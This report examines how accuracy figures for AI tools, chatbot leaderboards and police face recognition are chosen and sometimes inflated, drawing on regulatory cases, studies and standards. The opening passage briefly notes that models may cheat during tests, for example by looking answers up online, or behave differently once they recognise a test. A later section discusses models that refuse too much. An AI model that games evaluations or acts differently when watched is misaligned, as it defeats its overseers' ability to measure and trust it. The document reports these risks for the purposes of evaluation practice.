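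The guidance concentrates on the protocol, where it is more specific than anything in EU law. Testers should record every setting they tried, including discarded ones. When an AI model grades the answers, testers should check a representative sample of its grades against human judgement. They should keep full logs and read them for signs that a model cheated, for instance by looking up the answers online. They should also note any sign that the model recognised it was being tested, since it might behave differently with real users.

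The rule about holding back questions matters because choosing a prompt by its score on the test questions can inflate that score. Suppose a vendor tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt has a true success rate of 70%, with random failures. The best of the 20 will score about 78% on average. On questions the vendor hasn't used for tuning, the same prompt will score about 70%.

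Scoring only on questions held back from tuning makes the final score less precise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offers a rule of thumb of tuning on 80% of a benchmark's questions. For a 500-question benchmark, that leaves 100 for the final score, and the margin of error at 70% accuracy grows from about 4 points to 9. The network recognises that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage, so testers with a large benchmark can tune on a smaller share.

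The guidance recommends that testers choose a metric that fits their objective, such as average accuracy for typical performance or a worst-case figure for risk, and record how they combine several attempts at one question. The glossary describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that testers document and approve their plan before they start. Preregistration makes it hard to swap the metric afterwards for one that makes the results look better, but the guidance doesn't include it among its steps.

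The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the closest it comes to a pass mark is its advice to find a baseline, such as human performance on the same questions, for judging whether a score is strong or poor. For the benefits office, a baseline would be the share of questions its own staff get wrong. The guidance doesn't specify whether the chatbot has to do better than the staff, match them or only come close.

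The guidance also excludes tests of agents and of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. If an office wants to know how likely a chatbot is to make things up, which NIST calls confabulation, the guidance may cover only part of its question.

### Which of the five choices are settled?

| | Property | Metric | Test set | Protocol | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
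| AI 800-2 (draft) | Tester, as the first step | Tester | Tester, to suit the objective | Tester, who records the settings | None |
| AI 800-3 | Accuracy, in either of two senses | Tester, who states which sense | Tester | Tester | None |
| AITE | Whoever supplies the data | NIST | Whoever supplies the data; secret from vendors | NIST | None |
| TEVV-Athlon (draft) | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation | Left to the organisation |
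| International network | Tester | Tester, to suit the objective | Tester, who holds part of it back | Tester, under detailed advice | None |

Only AITE prevents the vendor from choosing the metric, and it does so for just three tasks that few agencies buy software for. The other documents make a misleading choice of metric easier to detect if the vendor follows them and publishes the records.

The Princeton researchers pointed NIST to aviation, where aircraft systems have to meet reliability targets before they enter service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be. They suggested that AI evaluations could support similar thresholds. NIST would need to know the consequences of failure in each use to set such targets itself, and it has already concluded that it can't cover every use. A regulator or buyer that knows how much a wrongly refused benefit harms a claimant is better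 placed to set them.

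## Have vendors chosen favourable metrics?

Most guidance from the measurement institutes leaves the choice of metric to whoever runs the test, and for a product on sale that is usually the vendor. Some vendors have published figures far better than the ones outsiders found. The documented cases involve hospital software, legal research tools, a detector of AI-written text and a public ranking of chatbots. Several of the vendors could cite a test or definition that supported their number, so the cases are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they first appear.

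A vendor can make its product look better in four ways without inventing a result:

- It can pick the metric, as the vendor of System A would by advertising accuracy and leaving out recall.
- It can pick the test set, as the vendor of System B would by testing it on far more frauds than an agency really receives.
- It can pick which runs or model versions to report.
- It can define what counts as an error, so that some wrong answers drop out of the count.

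### What picking the best result does by itself

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and its vendor tests it on five separate sets of 200 cases. Scores on sets of this size vary by chance, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the true value) of about 2.1 points. The highest of five such scores averages 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so the vendor's best score will typically be about 92.5% by chance alone.

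For a system with true accuracy *p*, tested on several sets of *n* cases each, the expected best score is roughly

*p* + *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *c* depends only on the number of sets. It is 1.16 for five sets, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Larger sets shrink the effect. With 2,000 cases in each set, the best of five would average about 90.8%.

The extra points matter most near a pass mark. If a contract requires 93%, this system has a 9% chance of reaching it on a single set, but a 39% chance if the vendor tests it on five sets and submits the best result. Reporting a margin of error doesn't solve the problem, because the usual formula assumes the vendor ran one test. If the vendor pooled all 1,000 cases, it would report about 90%, plus or minus 2 points.

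Changing the metric or test set can shift a score by much more than two or three points, but a gain of that size could still decide a close tender.

### Twenty-seven versions before one launch

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks chatbots. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that an unstated policy let a few large developers enter many unreleased versions of their models, look at the scores and publish only the one they preferred.

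The researchers identified private versions in about 5,800 votes they collected from the site between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, plus 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had ten. University laboratories had none, and the researchers concluded that only certain developers knew about the option.

To measure the advantage of a second entry, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1069 and 1052. Four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them, so each could have gained or lost a place depending on which score was used. The researchers also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

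The margin of error on the identical copies was about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above their true level on average, by luck alone. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so it had more to gain from picking the best one. Singh and colleagues simulated that situation but report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

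When versions really differ, the winner may well be the best of them, so the choice isn't pure luck. Customers benefit if that version is also the one on sale, but the site did not guarantee that the model it ranked was the one developers sold access to.

Entering more versions also helps a vendor by collecting more visitors' questions, which it can use for training. When the researchers trained a model mostly on data from the site, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks barely improved. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had models in the ranking. They disclose this, and the result of the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's view of Meta.

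### A 98% claim from somebody else's test

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text. Until June 2024, its website advertised 98% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took action against the company in 2025.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build the underlying model. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published its results on academic and non-academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy, but the company quoted the academic result and ran no tests on marketing copy. It also falsely told customers that the tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

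The students' figures for non-academic text were much lower. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

The regulator also chose its metric. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC called 53% the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, but the complaint shows that this is its recall, the share of AI-written text that it caught. If half the passages in the mixture were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the tool cleared about 96% of human writing, whereas a coin toss, to which the complaint compares the tool, would clear only half.

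Workado's 98.3% figure was wrong for both marketers and students. The complaint's comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether readers will detect AI-written copy, but the roughly 4% false alarm rate matters more for a student whose teacher uses the tool.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations (FTC, *Decision and Order*, 2025). According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company needs competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work. It must also post a description of that evidence online within a day of making the claim. The order normally lasts 20 years.

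### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that writes summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General (2024) called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" when announcing a settlement in September 2024, and said that at least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

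An earlier announcement by Pieces Technologies (2023) gave its severe hallucination rate as "<.001" in the headline points and "less than 0.1%" in the text. These agree, because 0.001 is 0.1% written as a proportion. The later advertisements claimed less than 0.001%, which is a hundred times lower. Across the million summaries the company had produced by August 2023, the earlier rate would mean fewer than 1,000 severe hallucinations and the later one fewer than ten. The lower figure could reflect a real improvement or a percent sign mistakenly added to 0.001.

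A rate that low is also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. For a rate below one in 1,000, checking about 3,000 and finding none would be enough.

The severe hallucination rate depends on how the company defines "severe". The company could report a rate of 0.001% even if 2% of summaries contained a hallucination of some kind, provided it classed only one in 2,000 of those summaries as severe. Its announcement also credits the low rate partly to human supervision, so the figure describes the software and its supervisors together. The announcement adds that the company guaranteed the rate in its contracts, but the strength of that guarantee depends on the definition of "severe" and the method of counting.

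WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) says the agreement requires Pieces, for five years, either to explain what any advertised metric means and how the company calculates it, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company said that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, and that Pieces had been developing a risk classification for hallucinations because the industry had none.

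### "Hallucination-free" legal research

In 2023 and 2024 the two largest American legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, sold research tools that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Mike Dahn, head of product management for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, said that searching the database before answering reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

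Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to the tools in spring 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't later drop any that the tools answered well. Legal experts graded each answer by hand as accurate if it was correct and cited real support, incomplete if it declined the question or lacked citations, and hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

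| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 18% |
| Hallucinated ÷ (accurate + hallucinated) | 21% | 44% | about 47% |

The last row and Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate are calculated from the other figures. A fourth reviewer re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time, so a difference of a single percentage point means little. Westlaw's answers were about 60% longer than Lexis+ AI's, which gave them more room for a false statement. Both companies have since changed their products, so the results are better evidence about the 2023 and 2024 advertisements than about the current tools.

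LexisNexis did not dispute the errors. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it explained that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This means that a link leads to a real document, which may not support the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, the tool offered a real case decided by a different judge. They point out that under LexisNexis's definition, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still be hallucination-free.

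The company also chose a favourable metric for its headline. It correctly announced that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI, but the two products had almost the same hallucination rate, which was the subject of the study.

### Why Thomson Reuters said 90% and Stanford said 42%

The researchers first tested only Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, which searches practical guides rather than case law. The company objected that this was "not its intended use", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that Dahn's "nearly zero" had referred to the Westlaw product, which the study had left out. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests from the researchers for access to that product, but granted it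 after the first results came out. The Westlaw tool hallucinated on a third of the questions.

Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". In those tests, two lawyers graded each of several hundred real research questions, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included kinds of questions that customers rarely ask.

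The published numbers allow a rough check of that explanation. The reply doesn't list the rare kinds of question, but they are most likely the 22 with a false premise and the 30 that only ask for a fact, such as who wrote an opinion. Even if Westlaw had failed all 52, it would have been accurate on only 57% of the other 150. Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would raise its overall score from 42% to 67%.

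The two assumptions together produce 90%. Westlaw hallucinated on about 67 questions, so if 52 of those were the unusual ones, only 15 of the remaining 150 answers contained a hallucination. But that requires the tool to have hallucinated on every false-premise question, and the researchers found the tools most accurate on that category. A more likely explanation is that the company also counted some answers as accurate that the researchers didn't, such as a correct answer with a wrong citation. The reply doesn't define accuracy, so nobody outside the company can check this.

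Researchers can still choose hard questions when they register them in advance, and more than a third of the questions in this test concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed. Lawyers do ask such questions, but the researchers chose the mix for their test, as the company did for the 90% figure.

By August 2024 the company's position had shifted. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) argued against the word "hallucination" because people often use it only for invented material, while customers care at least as much about real cases that don't fit the question. Dahn wanted to sort errors by harm, and considered a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer a low risk because a lawyer who reads the source will notice. Customers had by then asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions. If the company's own 90% accuracy figure was right, about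 150,000 of the answers would have contained an inaccuracy.

### How much of this was deliberate?

Meta entered 27 versions of a model, so its selection was deliberate. It is less clear whether Meta meant to mislead anyone. Developers often finish with several candidate versions and need some way to choose. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing, but they object to hiding the other scores.

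LexisNexis also seems to have chosen its words deliberately, since it repeated the same narrow promise after the study. The promise covered only "linked legal citations", but a busy lawyer would probably remember "hallucination-free" instead.

Workado's case is the clearest example of a misleading test set, but the FTC does not allege in its complaint that the company knew the figure was wrong. The students had also published the lower results, so anyone who copied the 98.3% could have found them. The false statement about blog posts and Wikipedia is harder to explain as a careless reading of the students' results.

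The dispute between Thomson Reuters and the researchers comes closest to an honest disagreement. The two sides used different questions and apparently different definitions, and the tool's homepage had warned users about inaccuracies since its launch. But the company's refusals to grant access count against it, because they delayed the only outside check.

The evidence on Pieces is inconclusive. The attorney general did not announce a measured rate to compare with the company's, and the settlement allowed the company to stand by its figure, which it did in a statement to the HIPAA Journal.

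### Which of these figures would the rules have allowed?

Consumer protection law works best against figures that lack suitable evidence. The settlements with Workado and Pieces let each company choose its own metric. Pieces can still advertise a "severe hallucination rate" if it explains what the term means and how the rate is calculated, and Workado can advertise any figure that is well supported and not misleading.

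Workado's claim would also fail under the EU AI Act if its tool counted as high-risk, because Article 9 requires tests that suit the system's intended purpose. The other practices are harder to fault:

| Practice | EU AI Act, for a high-risk system | US memo M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best of five test sets | Article 9 requires metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but no particular number of test sets | The developer chooses which scores go on the model card |
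| Counting only severe errors | The provider declares its own metric, and an authority could dispute that it is appropriate | Allowed, unless the agency asks for other scores |
| Publishing the best of 27 versions | Allowed if the provider sells that version and its accuracy is appropriate | Allowed |
| Promising only that the links are real | Not a measure of how well the tool answers questions, so probably not enough | Allowed in the documents, though false answers could still break the duty to be truthful |

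The international network of measurement institutes comes closer to preventing selection by asking testers to record the settings they discarded, but vendors are not legally required to follow this guidance.

### What happened in 2026, and what about public contracts?

The FTC has continued to bring cases over AI products, though not always about numerical claims. In August 2026 it finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total over an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). The FTC alleged that the firms had deceived customers about the service itself. Deception of this kind is easier to establish than a flattering choice of test set.

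The FTC has also proposed a policy on accuracy. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that companies could face enforcement if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with state AI laws such as Colorado's, because doing so might deceive consumers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and urged the agency to concentrate on protecting consumers. Workado's accuracy could be checked by counting its correct results, but a dispute under the proposed policy could depend on whose answer is accurate.

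None of these cases was about a government tender, so they are only indirect evidence about public contracts and don't show how often bidders choose flattering figures. Anyone with access to a product can test an advertised claim by trying some questions, as the Stanford researchers did with the legal tools. But under M-26-04, vendors give their documents to the buyer and nobody is required to publish them, so a journalist or rival bidder may never see a figure in a bid, let alone the four other test sets.

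Bidders for public contracts have more to lose than Pieces, which paid nothing, because they can lose the contract if they fail. But the agency first has to notice the failure. If a vendor submits 92.5% for a system that is right 90% of the time, and the agency reruns the test on 200 cases of its own, its result will typically differ from the vendor's by only two or three points, which either side could reasonably attribute to chance.

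## What happens when the rule itself fixes the metric?

A vendor has less room to pick a flattering figure if an authority has already chosen the metric, as has happened in two fields. Testers of face recognition software agreed long ago on a pair of error rates, and NIST publishes vendors' results on them. In China, a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI sets minimum test set sizes and percentage pass marks.

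### Two error rates and one threshold

A face recognition system gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and declares that they show the same person if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it misses, or one minus the recall. As with the fraud software, raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so neither means much alone.

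ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, defines error rates and sets rules for measuring and reporting them, but it sets no pass mark. To compare vendors, testers usually hold one rate fixed and rank the systems by the other. In NIST's test of one-to-one comparisons, the default is one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*.

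Even then, the ranking can depend on where testers fix the false match rate. Take two hypothetical systems, J and K, whose scores follow bell curves. For photographs of different people, both systems' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For two good photographs of the same person, J's scores average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and K's average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Both systems need a threshold of about 3.7 to allow one false match in 10,000, and about 4.75 to allow one in a million. If one photograph shows the face from the side, J's average falls to 6 and K's to 7.

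| Share of same-person pairs missed | System J | System K |
|---|---|---|
| Good photographs, one false match in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Good photographs, one false match in a million | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Side-on photographs, one false match in a million | 10.6% | 13.1% |

J does better in the first row and K in the second, because J's scores are clustered closer to the threshold and a stricter setting excludes more of them. J also does better on side-on photographs, which lower K's scores more than J's. K is the better choice for an airport that photographs travellers head-on and wants the stricter setting, while J would suit a shop whose cameras catch people at an angle.

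Real rankings shift in the same way. In the March 2026 results, which covered more than 350 algorithms, the American company ROC ranked in the top ten for comparing mugshots taken at least 12 years apart but 14th when the visa photograph showed the face turned by 45 degrees or more.

### What face recognition vendors can still choose

NIST runs the vendors' software on its own computers, using photographs that it does not release. The vendor therefore does not control the metric, the test set or the protocol, and the same is true in NIST's newer blind tests of AI models. NIST also limits how many versions a vendor can display. In its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), NIST dropped older results because its policy was to list only two algorithms per developer. A company could not have shown 27 versions at once, though it could still submit a new one later.

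Vendors can still choose which results to advertise. Biometric Update's *TrueFace jumps into top ten in genuine face biometric template matching time* reported that TrueFace was promoting its seventh place out of 199, which was for speed. In 2020 ROC, then called Rank One, re-sorted NIST's results by each vendor's worst-performing demographic group and came 12th, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. More recently it ranked itself second on average error "among Western providers" (Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post ‘best in the West’ accuracy*).

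ROC also claimed first place for matching mugshots and for checking faces against visa photographs. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results too, and ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) lists first places in the same two categories. Both companies may have been right, since NIST keeps updating its tables and ROC may have counted only Western vendors. A buyer can check both companies' claims in NIST's tables, but can't check Thomson Reuters' 90% that way.

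Vendors can also opt out of testing. Rank One pointed out that several prominent competitors had not submitted an algorithm to the one-to-one test for three years or more.

An average error rate can also hide poor performance on hard cases. Most pairs of strangers look nothing alike, so a low false match rate doesn't show that a face recognition system can tell twins apart. NIST published a separate report on that problem, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022).

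Searching a database is harder than comparing two photographs, because each person in the database adds another chance of a false match. At one false match per million comparisons, a passer-by who is not on a watchlist of 18,000 people has about a 1.8% chance of matching someone on it. NIST therefore reports separate rates for searches. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that return a match, and the false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them.

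NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes two uses by their threshold. In "identification" the threshold is above zero, so the system returns only faces that score high enough. In "investigation" it is zero, so the system returns the closest faces whoever they are, and a person has to judge whether any is the right one. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that police inspectors found in November 2026 that some British investigators didn't know a match from a search of stored images was intelligence, not evidence. Officers had also uploaded blurred photographs and photographs with several faces. NIST's results for mugshots don't show how well a system handles such images.

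### One police deployment, two error rates

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) also uses live face recognition. Cameras scan people in the street, software compares each face with a watchlist, and an alert prompts officers to decide whether to stop someone. The Met told The Independent that a person who isn't on the watchlist has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a false alert, and that it had measured this using a method based on international standards.

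On 27 February 2020 the cameras scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus and produced eight alerts, seven of them wrong. The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* reported that officers questioned five innocent people. Seven false alerts among 8,600 faces is a rate of 0.081%, which is within the force's maximum of 1 in 1,000 even though 87.5% of that day's alerts were wrong.

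Both percentages count the same false alerts, but the police divide them by all the faces scanned and their critics divide them by all the alerts. The first figure suits a passer-by who wants to know the risk of being stopped by mistake, and the second, which is one minus the precision, suits an officer deciding how far to trust an alert. Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group, argued that the force's choice of the first overstates the software's accuracy. By its count, 150 of the 175 matches from 2016 to May 2023 were false, or about 85%, while the police quoted 0.017%. A study commissioned by the Met also divided by matches, and found 14 of 22 wrong.

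The campaigners also made a choice by pooling seven years of results. The 2017 Notting Hill Carnival alone accounts for 95 of the false matches. In the campaigners' own table, deployments from January 2022 onwards produced 16 matches recorded as true and three false, so about 16% of matches would be false. The campaigners object that the police recorded some matches as true without checking.

The Metropolitan Police's official record, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists every deployment from January to 16 October. The last column below gives the totals for its nearly 300 entries.

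| | Oxford Circus, 27 February 2020 | Cricklewood, 3 August 2026 | All deployments, January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned (estimates) | 8,600 | 3,500 | about 4.6 million |
| Alerts | 8 | 6 | about 2,880 |
| False alerts | 7 | 1 | 17 |
| False alerts ÷ faces | 0.081% | 0.029% | 0.0004% |
| False alerts ÷ alerts | 87.5% | 17% | 0.6% |

The record includes only the per-face rate for Cricklewood. The 17% is one false alert out of six, so one mistake more or less would change it a lot. Over the whole period, the share of alerts that were false, which is the metric critics prefer, is also low. The Met counts roughly 50 other alerts as true but unconfirmed, and even if all of those were wrong, the share would be only about 2.3%.

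The record has some errors. It lists seven alerts in Bromley on 29 September as neither true nor false. It gives the false alert rate for Uxbridge on 1 October as 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%. Somebody probably added a percent sign to a proportion, as Pieces may have done with its hallucination rate.

Between Oxford Circus in 2020 and the 2026 total, the rate of false alerts per face fell more than 200-fold. True alerts also became about five times as common, rising from one in 8,600 faces to one in about 1,600, which would lower the share of alerts that are wrong even if the software had not improved. The watchlist has grown from about 7,300 people to more than 18,000, and the force chooses where to put its cameras. Like the fraud software's precision, the share of wrong alerts depends on how many wanted people turn up. The rate per face is therefore the fairer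 way to compare two pieces of software, though the share of wrong alerts is the better guide to how a particular deployment affects people.

Neither figure includes wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert. The record has no column for them, and could hardly have one, since nobody knows who they were. On 21 August the cameras in Shoreditch scanned 2,953 faces and raised no alerts, so the false alert rate was 0%, and it would have been 0% however many wanted people the cameras had missed. The police also set the threshold, which was 0.64 throughout 2026. A stricter setting would lower both published rates but miss more wanted people.

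### Other ways to describe the same alerts

The Met also counts arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that scanning more than three million faces in the previous year produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. A false alert can still have consequences without an arrest. According to South West Londoner, officers once held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

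Averages can also hide which groups the errors affect. In the year to September 2025, eight of ten false alerts were for Black people. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more of ten false alerts would be for Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, the chance would be about 0.04%. The 2026 record has no breakdown by ethnicity, so outsiders can't run this test on the 17 false alerts.

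Police in Western Australia have had the same argument over a five-month trial. They reported nine false alerts among 1,380,882 faces, an error rate of 0.00065%, and Civil Liberties Australia disputed the calculation (Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026)). The trial led to 122 arrests. If each followed a separate correct alert, at most about 7% of the alerts were wrong.

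### What a Chinese chatbot has to score

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but it supports the filing that providers must complete before offering the public a service that could shape opinion. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

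The standard lists 31 kinds of risky content. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Another twelve cover commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and harm to individuals, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable content, which the standard ties to sensitive services such as medical information.

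Providers build three banks of questions and update them at least once a month.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for automatic checks | At least 90% of answers free of every risk, in both samples |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
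| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark is a requirement in the body of the standard. The other two appear in an appendix of reference methods.

The third bank tests whether a model refuses too much. A refusal contains no forbidden content, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first two tests, just as a model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero. It would fail the third, which must cover topics on which a nervous developer might make a model too quick to refuse, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes.

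The marks are averages over the bank, so a model can fail badly on one subject and still pass. The second bank must contain at least 20 questions for each of 17 risks. If a bank of 500 has 20 questions about inciting separatism, and the model answers all of them but refuses the other 480, its refusal rate is 96%. That is enough to pass, though an official who noticed would presumably object.

Truthfulness has even less weight. The standard directs providers to take technical measures to make answers more accurate and reliable but sets no numerical target for either. A bank of 2,000 test questions needs only 20 on inaccurate content and 20 on unreliable content. A model that failed all 40 and passed the rest would score about 98% on a test with a 90% pass mark. The standard also calls for answers that fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", so accuracy is judged partly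 by what most people believe. A separate document, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), contains metrics for how well models understand and generate material.

### Who runs the Chinese test

The provider first writes its question banks and assesses itself. It then sends the local office of the internet regulator its safety report, test questions, list of blocked keywords and test accounts, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in the city. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model, and the national office reviews both again. Some of the test accounts come without the provider's extra moderation filters, which lets the regulator test the model's unfiltered output, to which the 90% mark applies.

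In practice, the regulator seems to have demanded more than the minimum. *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (Axios, 2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator made companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives safe answers, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that it should refuse. Kroet reported the same year that officials were testing models on political topics and on President Xi Jinping. One company failed without learning exactly why, and passed after some guesswork.

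Official questions that companies can't see, random samples and monthly updates help guard against models tuned to the test. But the standard also suggests that developers train the model on a bank of risky questions and then retest it, and its training rules include no instruction to keep those questions out of the assessment. A company that fails can adjust its model and resubmit, so a model just short of the mark may eventually pass by luck.

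An industry of specialist agencies has grown up to prepare chatbots for the test, according to Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. Chinese regulators may not mind much, because they want models that refuse certain questions, and models trained this way do refuse them, at least when users phrase the questions as the agencies did.

The regulated companies also helped write the rules. The preface lists Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business among the drafting organisations, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The public can learn less about the European committee writing the accuracy standard. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that China could enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among its AI companies.

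### What carries over to open-ended language models

Both fields use pairs of error rates so that a system can't improve its score on one by doing nothing. Language model tests can do the same by reporting wrong answers together with declined questions. NIST's practice of holding one rate fixed while comparing the other is harder to copy. Testers can adjust the threshold in face recognition systems until every vendor has the same false match rate, but a chatbot has no such threshold. Testers can ask a chatbot to answer only above a stated level of confidence, as Kalai and colleagues propose, but they can't be sure that two models will interpret the instruction the same way.

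Test sets are also easier to keep hidden in face recognition, because NIST receives the software and runs it on its own machines. Many leading language models run only on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the first test sends the questions to that company. The tester then has to either trust the company not to keep them or write new ones.

The biggest difference is that a face comparison has a clear right answer. Once someone has labelled the photographs, a computer can grade any number of comparisons at almost no cost. Photographs of 10,000 different people make nearly 50 million pairs, enough to estimate a false match rate of one in a million, although the pairs aren't fully independent. To show that a chatbot's error rate is that low, testers would have to grade about three million answers without finding an error, and they would first have to agree on what counts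 as an error.

China's standard shows that a government can set numbers even for open-ended models. It set them for content that officials had already decided to forbid, and for refusals, which are easy to recognise. It set no number for accuracy, which requires somebody to know the right answer to each question. A benefits office is better placed than a national regulator to set one, at least for questions such as the amount of this year's weekly payment, because the law supplies the answer. It would have a harder time writing the correct answer for a claimant who asks whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

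## How can a contract or a rule close the gap?

A benefits office can look up the right answer to most of its callers' questions, so it could require a chatbot to meet a set level of accuracy. It still has to keep the vendor from choosing how accuracy is measured. Several remedies would help, though each takes somebody's time or money and none works well alone.

### Naming the metric before the bids arrive

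A buyer can prevent bidders from choosing their own metric by naming it in the call for bids. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) set its own measures for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses the government website's guidance to answer questions. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including whether answers stick to the guidance, whether the facts are right and complete, and how often the chatbot answers. GDS developed the chatbot itself, but a buyer could put the same criteria in a contract.

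The buyer also has to decide how to count partly right answers. GDS reports 90% accuracy in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and its assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of advice on the US food assistance programme SNAP, gives partial credit. Each question has about seven criteria, and the score is the share of all criteria that a model meets. The best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%. If a model met each of seven criteria 90% of the time, independently, it would score 90% but meet all seven on only 48% of questions.

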